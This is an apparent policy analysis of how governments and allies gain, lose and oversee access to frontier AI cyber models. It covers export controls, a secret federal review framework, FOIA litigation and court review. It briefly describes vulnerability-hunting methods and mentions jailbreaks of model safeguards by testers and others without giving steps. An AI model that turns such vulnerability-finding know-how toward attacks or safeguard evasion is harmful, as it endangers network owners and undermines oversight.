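Spyware offers the closest precedent. The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, a program that takes over a target's phone, and says it supplies only governments it has vetted. Poland, a member of NATO and the European Union, used it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used Pegasus to hack Krzysztof Brejza's phone while he was running the opposition's 2019 election campaign. After voters replaced the government in 2023, the new justice minister reported that Polish services had used Pegasus against nearly 600 people in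 six years, and parliament opened an inquiry.

The Polish case partly supports the argument, because an election led to an investigation that an authoritarian state would not have allowed. But the investigation came years after the hacking. Democracy made correction more likely but did not prevent the abuse, so a supplier would still need to know how a particular agency planned to use a model and who would oversee that use.

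### Three tests applied to five countries

A rule for "democratic states" needs a way to decide which states qualify. A supplier could use a published democracy index, a mutual-defence treaty with the United States, or the country groups in American export regulations.

The table uses two indexes covering 2024. One comes from the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, and the other from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem calls a country an "electoral autocracy" if it holds multiparty elections but the elections are not fair enough or freedoms such as speech and association are too limited.

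| Country | EIU | V-Dem | Mutual-defence treaty with the US | US export-control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Flawed democracy | Electoral autocracy | Yes, through NATO | A:5 |
| Turkey | Hybrid regime | Electoral autocracy | Yes, through NATO | A:5 |
| India | Flawed democracy | Electoral autocracy | No | A:5 |
| Singapore | Flawed democracy | Electoral autocracy | No | A:6 |
| United Arab Emirates | Authoritarian regime | Closed autocracy | No | D:3 and D:4 |

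Countries in group A:5 can receive many controlled goods without an individual licence, and those in A:6 can receive a narrower range. Group D is for countries that raise particular concerns, and it includes the Emirates because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missile technology.

The United Arab Emirates fails every test, but the other four countries get mixed results. Turkey fails both democracy indexes but is a US treaty ally and belongs to the most favoured export group. India qualifies under the export groups and the EIU's index but has no defence treaty with the US. Singapore counts as a democracy only in the EIU's index, where it scores slightly above the cut-off, and it has partial export privileges. Hungary passes every test except V-Dem's index.

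The choice of index therefore matters as much as the choice of test. V-Dem classes none of the five as a democracy, while the EIU classes three of them as democracies. A supplier that required the EIU's "full democracy" rating would have to exclude the United States, which the EIU also classed as flawed. Indexes also go out of date quickly. Hungary held a parliamentary election in April 2026, well after the year these ratings cover.

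The export groups have little to do with democracy, so using them avoids arguments about elections. They mostly reflect whether a country takes part in agreements on sensitive technology and whether goods sent there might end up somewhere else. These criteria are relevant to a model's weights, which a thief could copy, but less so to a hosted model that the developer can monitor and switch off. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule used a separate list of 18 favoured partners. None of these five was on it, and neither was Poland.

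Commercial ties do not follow the divide between democracies and other states either. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that OpenAI's programme for partner countries has included nationwide chatbot access in the United Arab Emirates. An ordinary chatbot is much less sensitive than a cyber model, but the arrangement shows that OpenAI doesn't treat regime type as a bar to close cooperation.

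All three tests also apply to whole countries, while developers mostly supply organisations. Turkey's intelligence service and a children's hospital in Ankara would get the same result, although they would use the model very differently. Anthropic avoided this problem in June, when it based its explanation for choosing new Glasswing partners on the harm an attack on them could do and didn't mention how their countries are governed.

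### How naming a threat changes who decides

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how an issue becomes a security matter, a process they call securitisation. A state may ignore an issue or deal with it through ordinary politics, with public debate, budgets and laws. Or someone may present it as a threat to survival that justifies emergency measures. Calling something a security issue, they write, "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

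To securitise an issue, a political leader, an agency or a company names something that must survive, such as a state or its power grid, and claims that it faces an urgent threat. An audience must then accept the claim strongly enough to tolerate measures it would otherwise resist. If the audience doesn't, the speaker has only attempted to securitise the issue.

Anthropic's April statement fits the beginning of this process. The company cited a threat to the infrastructure of democratic states as its reason for withholding a product. It needed nobody's permission to do that, so it broke no ordinary rules. The Commerce Department's June letter went further, because it bypassed public debate. But it relied on an existing law, and ordinary politics continued, with a lawsuit and questions from Congress. Under the theory, this would be a partial securitisation at most.

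The theory also helps explain a risk AI companies take when they describe their models as a matter of national security. After Anthropic did so, it was harder for the company to object when officials treated its model that way. In June, White House officials used Dario Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons against him.

The word "democratic" widens the appeal by describing the threat as one to a group of states rather than to one country. Allies have more reason to support restrictions that protect them too. But people outside that group may see its lead in AI as a threat. Anthropic's *2028* quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after Mythos Preview appeared, that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Officials in Beijing could use that comparison to justify emergency measures of their own.

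Securitisation theory offers no way to tell whether a threat is real. The results on UK AISI's Zero Energy range are good evidence that this threat is real, no matter who cites them or why. The theory also concentrates on public claims, while Didier Bigo and other scholars argue that much security policy grows out of the routine work of professionals. Their account better describes the classified threshold for covered models, since the NSA's director can set it without persuading the public.

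### Objections and replies

Some critics would call "democratic" a flattering word for "allied", and there is evidence for this. In April, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI was briefing American agencies and the other Five Eyes countries on its new cyber model. OpenAI has since supplied NATO institutions, whose members include Turkey, and agencies in several European countries. Defenders can reply that alliance is a sensible test in its own right. Allies share networks and secrets, so a weakness in one can expose the others, and they already have agreements on handling classified information. This is a good reason to serve allies early, but it rests on American security interests, and the companies should say so instead of implying that they have compared political systems. Alliance also doesn't explain every decision, since Ukraine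 has access but no defence treaty with Washington.

Another objection is that the label directs attention to abuse by foreign governments and provides no check on the government at home. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was partly about surveillance of Americans, partly supports this objection. Defenders of the label can reply that Anthropic was able to sue and won in one court, which would be hard to imagine in China. That is a real difference, but the lawsuit depended on Anthropic knowing what the government wanted and being able to afford a legal fight. Someone whom an agency secretly hacks with the help of a model may never learn of it, and so be unable to go to court.

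The remaining objection is that the rule would deny these models to defenders in excluded countries. Chatham House warns of a world in which most governments and central banks depend on American companies for their cybersecurity. Badly defended networks in one country can also endanger other countries, including democracies, as when WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Even countries that side with the United States or China are not guaranteed access to the best models in a crisis.

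Excluded countries still get the patches for shared software, as supporters of a restricted list can point out, but those patches don't protect a local tax system or a national payments network that only domestic engineers maintain. Supporters can also argue that an authoritarian government could force a company to hand over its account. That risk is serious for the least restricted models, which will write and run exploits. It is much smaller for a version that can only scan code the user has shown it owns, because a hostile government would learn little from those scans that it could use against anyone else.

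## How allied governments get access

A government outside the United States usually gets access to an American cyber model directly from the developer. It can test the model before release, apply for access as a defender, or rely on an alliance body such as NATO that has its own arrangement. The US government doesn't have to sign any of these arrangements, but it can cut off access, as it did for Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

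### Testing in return for early access

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. It relies on voluntary arrangements, including non-binding memoranda of understanding that the British government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Developers often supply a model before launch, sometimes with its cyber safeguards switched off.

In return, developers get results from tests they would find hard to build themselves, such as the Zero Energy range. UK AISI also looks for ways around developers' safeguards, as it did with Fable 5. Customers are more likely to trust a public body's published findings than a company's claims about its own product. Britain gets early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

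Testing a model doesn't give British hospitals or ministries the right to use it on their own systems. They need a separate arrangement for that, and a developer can agree to either testing or use without agreeing to both.

The European Union has more legal power than Britain but less testing capacity. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request access to the most advanced models to evaluate them, and to fine developers that break the rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. But the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission plans to support a European one in 2027. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Commission's AI Office began enforcing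 the rules with a team of 36. The Commission can also request access only for evaluation, so it can't make a developer let a Portuguese power company use a model to search the company's own software for flaws.

### OpenAI's foreign partners

Soon after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had trusted access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI has since named other public bodies in Europe. The table lists the European and NATO bodies whose access OpenAI has described.

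| Public body | What OpenAI supplies | Use |
|---|---|---|
| NATO Communications and Information Agency | Advanced cyber models | Protecting NATO's networks |
| ENISA | Cyber models through Daybreak, including GPT-6 Astra | Searching software that EU institutions use; testing |
| ANSSI, France's cyber agency, and its German counterpart | Cyber models | National cyber defence |
| CERT Polska, Poland's incident response team | GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol | Searching router software |
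| Ukraine's digital ministry | Daybreak | Protecting civilian infrastructure |

NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI. This figure measures usage, but not how many flaws NATO has found or attacks it has stopped. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in November NATO operators also built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help at Crossed Swords, an exercise organised by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. OpenAI says the training emphasised human oversight.

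American officials influenced the terms of this access before any foreign agency applied. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5とGPT‑5.5‑CyberでTrusted Access for Cyberを拡大* (2026), the Japanese version of a May announcement, explains that the company designed its approach after talking to security leaders in the US federal and state governments and in major companies. It doesn't mention talks with foreign governments.

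India isn't on the June list, but its agencies may have access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic added partners in more than 15 countries to the project that month and hasn't named them. Weak security in India can affect people elsewhere. In October, researchers revealed that eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the certificates browsers use to check websites' identities, had used an extremely weak cryptographic key. This potentially put users across the internet at risk, according to The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*.

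### What the European agencies found

The best-documented result comes from Poland. CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) describes six flaws in the software of routers made by MikroTik, a Latvian company. The team found them with two OpenAI models, which it accessed through Government and Trust Agency Collaboration, a programme for public bodies.

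One flaw affected SSH, a common way to log in to a machine remotely. The router didn't compare a user's whole public key with the one on record, so an attacker who knew the username and one part of the key could make a different key that the router would accept. Another gave full control to someone who entered a specially written username. An attacker could combine two of the six flaws to take over a router without a password.

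The models compared software versions, read technical standards and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. One productive method was to map the steps of a connection and check how the router responded when steps were skipped, repeated or reordered. The researchers chose where to search, built an isolated laboratory and retested each finding on a clean machine. They found that preparing this work and weeding out false results took the most labour.

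Restricted access probably helped mainly by reducing refusals. On CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws in real software, OpenAI reports a score of 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 81.8 per cent for the ordinary model, GPT-5.5. The difference in skill is small, but the ordinary model is much more likely to refuse to write an exploit.

Attackers had been using the combined flaws since at least 2 September, three days before CERT Polska (2026) published its formal list. They may have found the flaws by comparing the patched software with the old version, or independently. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* cites a 5 September scan that found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices whose SSH service was reachable from the internet, but didn't check how many were vulnerable. CERT Polska confirmed that MikroTik's patches stopped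 the attacks, so its work gave owners a defence while the attacks were under way.

ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws, all now fixed. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* describes the most serious, in an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program didn't check whether someone had already used an account recovery link, so an attacker who obtained a used link could reset the password and take over the account.

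In November ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for EU institutions, reported on a larger review of 27 software projects. According to OpenAI's summary, maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95 per cent of them. A high rate matters because false reports waste the time of maintainers who already have too many reports to read. But this rate covers only the issues that maintainers had assessed, and human reviewers may have removed weaker ones first. The agencies also used models from other developers, so the result doesn't reflect the performance of OpenAI's models alone.

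### The EU's wait for Mythos

Anthropic's first group of Mythos partners in April was mainly American and included no EU-based organizations, according to Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. UK AISI was already testing the model. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

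In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access. Techzine reported that ENISA had been added to the programme, but the agency did not have the model yet. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners had received it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

The export control order accounts for at most 18 days of that wait, from 12 to 30 June. Some of the remaining ten weeks may be due to Anthropic's talks with US officials about its Glasswing partners, which continued after 30 June, or to negotiations over security or the terms of use. Neither side has publicly explained the delay.

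Clubic reports that ENISA spent months asking OpenAI for access before getting it in July. With that arrangement in place, ENISA got GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September. This suggests that a government should negotiate general terms in advance instead of applying for each model after launch.

Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration ENISA was testing after September, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had separately released Mythos 5.1, a restricted version with different safeguards. If ENISA had a more restricted version than American partners did, its tests could understate what the model can do.

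An agency without access to the model could still benefit from others' findings. By early June, Anthropic was letting Glasswing partners share what they found with outside security teams, regulators and software maintainers. Sharing does little to protect software that only one allied country uses, because American partners have no reason to search it.

### How allies responded to the June order

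The Commerce Department made no exception for allies when it barred foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among those affected, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. UK AISI lost access to both models midway through its tests.

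The order also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees until the department exempted them on 26 June. A Canadian employee could therefore use Mythos 5 again four days before Anthropic was allowed to supply it to the Canadian government without a licence.

Some of the strongest public criticism came from Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Anthropic. He called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the U.S. government wouldn't use this kind of leverage (The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*). Cohere would gain if foreign customers left Anthropic, but he was right about the leverage. The News International reports that French and German intelligence agencies turned to European suppliers.

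Vincent Strubel, who heads ANSSI, told Clubic that month that France's certification for cloud services that meet strict security rules protects against some ways a foreign government could shut a service down. But the certificate can't guarantee access to a technology if its home government blocks the export. He wanted national or European alternatives, though he thought complete self-sufficiency would make no sense.

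The Commission published its action plan on 7 July, a week after the controls ended. It complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can use the best models. The Commission and ENISA are due to write a blueprint by the end of 2026 that suggests how developers should choose which European organisations get access and what security those organisations need. The blueprint will also plan for the withdrawal of a model by its developer or by "a third-country authority", as happened in June. As guidance, it won't oblige developers to supply anyone. The Commission is also considering joint purchases, which could give smaller member states more bargaining power.

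### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes partners jointly warned about frontier AI on 22 June, while the order was still in force. Resilient Cyber quotes their statement that the models could "fundamentally reshape cyber capabilities within months rather than years". DiMolfetta reports that the partners expected AI to speed up both attacks and defence.

At that point, four of the five governments, all close intelligence partners of the US, could not use Mythos 5 without an American licence. The US could agree with them about the danger and still withhold one of the best tools for finding flaws. The department exempted trusted American organisations before the controls ended, and it could have exempted the allies' cyber agencies too. That is true even if, as American officials might argue, they were fixing a specific security problem and the restriction lasted less than three weeks.

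### Can a foreign government be a trusted partner?

Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention allies, so it leaves open whether foreign governments can become trusted partners. A developer could argue that the British health service and the Polish power grid count as the critical infrastructure the order aims to protect, but American officials could answer that they meant infrastructure in the United States.

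The unpublished framework may settle whether foreign governments can get access under the order, but no public account of it describes a place for them. No foreign government is confirmed to have received a covered frontier model under section 3. Anthropic's June partners included government organisations, but the company announced them on the day Trump signed the order, before the framework existed. OpenAI's arrangements with European agencies show that a foreign public body can be what the company calls a trusted partner, but not that American officials approved it through the order's process.

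Under section 3, trusted partners get a model before the public does. A foreign agency that instead joins a company's own programme may get it later, as ENISA did with Astra. Neither status would protect the agency from an export control order.

### Depending on a service that Washington can end

A foreign government risks the most from losing access to an American model when it uses the model for continuous work. Clubic reports that ENISA and CERT-EU have used advanced models since July to monitor EU institutions around the clock. If the supplier shut them off during an attack, the agencies would lose part of their defence. An interruption would do less harm to a search for flaws. CERT Polska's six findings would still be useful if OpenAI withdrew its models, and MikroTik's patches would keep working.

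A foreign agency that sends its own code to a hosted model reveals information about its weaknesses to a company subject to American law. This may be acceptable for open-source software, which anyone can read, but it is a greater concern for a defence ministry's private systems.

The harm from going without these models is hard to measure. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI help and made public in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for flaws in general. Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, which had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. On these figures, a country without Mythos was not facing large numbers of attacks on the flaws Mythos had found. But most of those findings hadn't been published,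 and attackers may exploit more of them later. VulnCheck also found that half of all exploited flaws were now attacked within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier.

In October, weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, led some European government bodies to take their sites offline because they feared they couldn't patch in time. The seven specialists interviewed for the report in The Indian Express agreed that defenders had less time than before but disagreed about whether AI would cause a surge in successful attacks. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file transfer tool curl, argued that many flaws AI finds are exotic and hard to exploit.

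The main problem for many organisations is slow patching, which access to a better model would not solve. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45 per cent of IT service management providers took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. These companies run systems for other organisations, so one slow provider can expose many customers. Giving such a provider Mythos would mostly add to its backlog of uninstalled patches. National agencies and software makers would benefit more, because they can turn the vulnerabilities they find into patches that protect other organisations.

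Europe could build its own frontier models, but the Commission estimates that this would take hundreds of billions of euros, most of it from private investors. It argues that not building them could cost even more, though it gives no figure. The Commission has committed about €200 million to AI for cybersecurity under the current EU budget. Even with far more money, a European equivalent of Mythos would probably arrive too late to help with the flaws that models are finding now.

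Open-weight models are a more practical backup for the next few years because no government can withdraw a copy that an agency runs on its own machines. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* urged European institutions to adapt in April, and in its plan, the Commission tells operators to start using available models, including open-source ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an agency would need to test one carefully before trusting it with sensitive work.

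For most allies, using American models now is worth the risk as long as they keep a substitute ready. On 12 June, Fable 5 was shut down less than five hours after Lutnick's letter, which is too little time for an agency to choose another model, check its security and connect it to its own network. Allies can accept an interruption when they are searching code, but they should not rely on a single American supplier for round-the-clock monitoring.

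## What Congress, the courts and the public can check

In 2026 American officials made many access decisions under rules they hadn't published, and explained those decisions mostly through unnamed sources. Someone who suspects a mistake or a favour can go to court, go to Congress or request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which is open to anyone. Officials could also publish the rules.

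| Check | What it can reveal | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Criteria and procedure | Nothing directly, though outsiders can point out when officials break the rules | Officials decide whether to publish |
| FOIA request | Federal records that no exemption protects | Nothing directly | Broad exemptions and slow lawsuits |
| Court | The reasons and evidence behind a decision | Can suspend an order or strike it down | Very limited review of export controls |
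| Congressional committee | Testimony, briefings and documents | Can propose laws and spending limits | Usually needs a majority to compel answers |

### The dispute over the framework

Officials finished the voluntary review framework under Executive Order 14409 by the 1 August deadline. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House would give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

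The White House's position on disclosing the framework seems to have hardened. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the benchmark and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. A White House spokesperson later said that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By 30 October, ONCD, the White House cyber office, was claiming a national security exemption for the whole framework.

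Constantin's report may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the framework afterwards. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, lets them classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes responsibility for that particular document. But several companies had already seen the framework, and the White House hasn't explained what made it more sensitive in October than in August.

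In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, which have seen the rules, while everyone else has to work without knowing them.

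Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for the framework on 1 September, is more worried about government power. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on the nonprofit's website, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress. The claim about companies goes too far, because section 3(c) of the order rules out a permission requirement. The claim about customers is closer to the truth, since the order gives officials a role in selecting early users.

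The White House still hadn't released the framework by early December.

### How much needs to be secret?

There is a good case for keeping much of the process secret. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A published threshold would also let a developer keep a model just below it.

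Critics often compare the framework with drug approvals, where the public can see the method. Semafor's *View* column replies that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, and that the real use of the reviews is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both cyberattacks and defence, which a government would want to keep private. If the NSA learned that a new model could break into a certain kind of network, announcing this would warn foreign targets before the agency could use that capability.

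These arguments justify hiding what officials test and learn, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding who runs the review, how long each step takes or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes a similar distinction and argues that there is no justification for hiding definitions such as "covered model" and "state of the art".

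| Information | Reason to keep it secret | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Developers could train on them, and adversaries could see which attacks officials can detect | The kinds of skill tested |
| Exact threshold | Developers could aim just below it | A general description of the dangerous capability |
| Intelligence about hostile groups | It could expose sources | Usually nothing |
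| Unfixed flaws and jailbreaks | Attackers could use them | Details after a fix |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves would know whose accounts to steal | Numbers and sectors at once, names later |
| Names of participating developers | Little, since several have confirmed that they cooperate | The names |
| Procedure, deadlines and definitions | Little, apart from a few security details | The text, with those details removed |

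The government has already published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, except for a classified annex, even though the unpatched flaws that the process covers are at least as sensitive as a model review. There is no public evidence that publishing the charter helped an adversary.

Whether to publish the partner list is a harder question, because outsiders obtained Mythos Preview through a supplier on the day Anthropic announced it. A public list would give other thieves more targets. But Anthropic itself named eleven launch partners, and thieves have less to gain once a model is on general sale. Publishing the names then would still let people check for favouritism.

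A written procedure would also settle some disputes about facts. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release of Fable 5. Axios' source said only that officials had not objected. If the review had ended with a written result, Anthropic could have shown which account was right when officials turned against the model three days after launch.

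Experts can also correct officials when decisions are public. Because Anthropic announced the June export order the same evening, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts could publish a letter supporting the company two days later. They couldn't have responded to a decision they didn't know about, such as a private one to keep a hospital off a partner list.

Before the White House told CAISI to halt its public reports in June, it had the centre take down a public announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and xAI (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). An attacker could have learned nothing about the tests from that announcement. The halt was not total, as CAISI has since published an assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, but that model is Chinese.

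### What the records request has shown

Protect Democracy requested records on 7 August. It then sued ONCD, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments, and asked for an injunction to get the unclassified records by 30 September. In mid-September it narrowed the request to the framework, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes.

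The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but officials then declined to produce key documents.

The refusal came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without disclosing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index. ONCD found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The records are the seven-page framework, dated 31 July; a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May; and 28 messages to AI laboratories about trusted partners. One of the messages is a letter from the Commerce Department and the rest are emails.

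ONCD relies on four FOIA exemptions, which differ in strength.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. ONCD claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Judges usually defer to plausible claims of this kind, so Exemption 1 is the government's best argument for withholding the framework. A judge can still read the document in private and order the release of any part that officials can reasonably separate from the classified material.

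Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law mainly protects the technical signs of an attack and the defensive measures that companies share with the government. It seems unlikely to cover a procedure that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. ONCD says the partner names come from confidential customer lists that laboratories gave it for national security purposes. Companies normally keep such lists private, and a laboratory might tell officials less if a competitor could request its customers' names. The law firm Jenner & Block's guide, *New AI Executive Order*, calls the order's confidentiality terms critical for developers that want to protect their models. But the exemption fits the list a laboratory submitted better than it fits an official's decision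 to approve or reject a customer.

Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act protects internal deliberations, legal advice and confidential communications with the president. It fits the draft order well, because the order's record includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The protections for drafts and internal papers don't seem to fit the framework, because it is finished and officials showed it to outside companies. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that papers exchanged between the Interior Department and Native American tribes were not internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests.

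The presidential privilege is harder to overcome. In a separate FOIA case about military strikes on boats, a judge rejected the government's other two privilege claims this autumn but was still weighing the presidential one, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. But Protect Democracy has a helpful precedent. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected this privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on global development that officials had circulated widely.

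Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November. A FOIA case can take years, and officials can keep using the framework in the meantime.

Even without the documents, the index shows that the messages run from 25 June to 17 September and identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The earliest was sent the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, five weeks before the framework was completed. This supports reports that officials approved OpenAI's first customers rather than just commenting on them, although the index doesn't name the model. The Commerce letter may be the one that restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

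The index lists no record described as terms for joining Gold Eagle. Either officials have no written terms, or the search missed them. The government cited only the draft order as the legal authority for both schemes. Officials need little authority to ask companies for voluntary help, but they would need more if clearance became compulsory in practice.

### What a court can review

A company that objects to a federal decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from that review and from the usual public comment requirement. Anthropic therefore couldn't have won an ordinary lawsuit by proving that Amazon's jailbreak was minor or that banning foreigners was a poor response to it.

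The court challenges to the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic show what ordinary review can achieve. Anthropic obtained main rulings from two courts within seven months. The California case also revealed the Pentagon's memo and the friendly email that the memo's author sent the day after the formal designation.

Courts can still ask whether the Commerce Department exceeded its powers, but only in extreme cases. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the department's export blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Xinjiang textile company, over alleged forced labour, because it saw no clear violation of a specific legal command. Anthropic would have had the same difficulty arguing that using a hosted model isn't an export, since lawyers disagree about that. It might have done better by arguing that the department skipped the procedure the act requires for emerging technologies.

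Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring such claims even though the law barred ordinary review of his dismissal. The justices held that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims.

One such claim is that the government denied a company a fair hearing. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court said the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply. The June letter gave Anthropic little to reply to. Bloomberg and Reuters both saw copies. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such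 as China and Russia. Both reports could be right if he named the legal ground but gave no facts to support it.

The fullest explanations appeared in the press. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. In court, the department would probably have had to choose between this explanation and the one about military intelligence. But a victory like Ralls's would have given the company disclosure and a chance to respond, and the department could then have issued the same order again. It could also have argued that the danger was too urgent to hold a hearing first.

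Anthropic might also have claimed, as it did successfully in California, that officials were punishing it for its public statements. It would have needed evidence of motive, such as the administration's anger at the company, but the order's withdrawal after 18 days would have weakened its case.

### The encryption cases

The closest precedents on free speech come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software. Posting the source code online could count as an export.

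Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on speech. The majority said that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for the whole process and allowed no judicial review. The full court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never produced a ruling.

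Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but said the government may regulate it because it also makes a computer do something. To do so, the government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test.

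Neither case fits Fable 5 well. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code, while Anthropic keeps its model secret and sells access to it. An open-weight developer's position is closer to theirs, but nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Customers could argue that the order stopped them from receiving the model's answers, which are text. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects such answers.

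If a court found that the order restricted speech, the department would have trouble defending it. The June letter had the same procedural faults that the *Bernstein* panel described. And under *Junger*, Anthropic could have argued that the ban would barely reduce the harm, citing its finding that other models gave the same help.

An order may end before any court rules on it. Once officials withdraw an order, a judge will usually dismiss the case, but may let it continue if the agency could easily do the same thing again. Anthropic had little reason to sue while it was negotiating, and Legion LegalTech's suit was only a week old when the controls ended. A company could disobey an order and raise its objections as a defence, but wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

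The voluntary review is even harder to challenge because, under section 5(c), the White House order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, or passed its technical details to a competitor, the developer would have to rely on a contract, trade secrets law or the constitution. A security firm left off a partner list would usually have none of these options.

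### What Congress has asked

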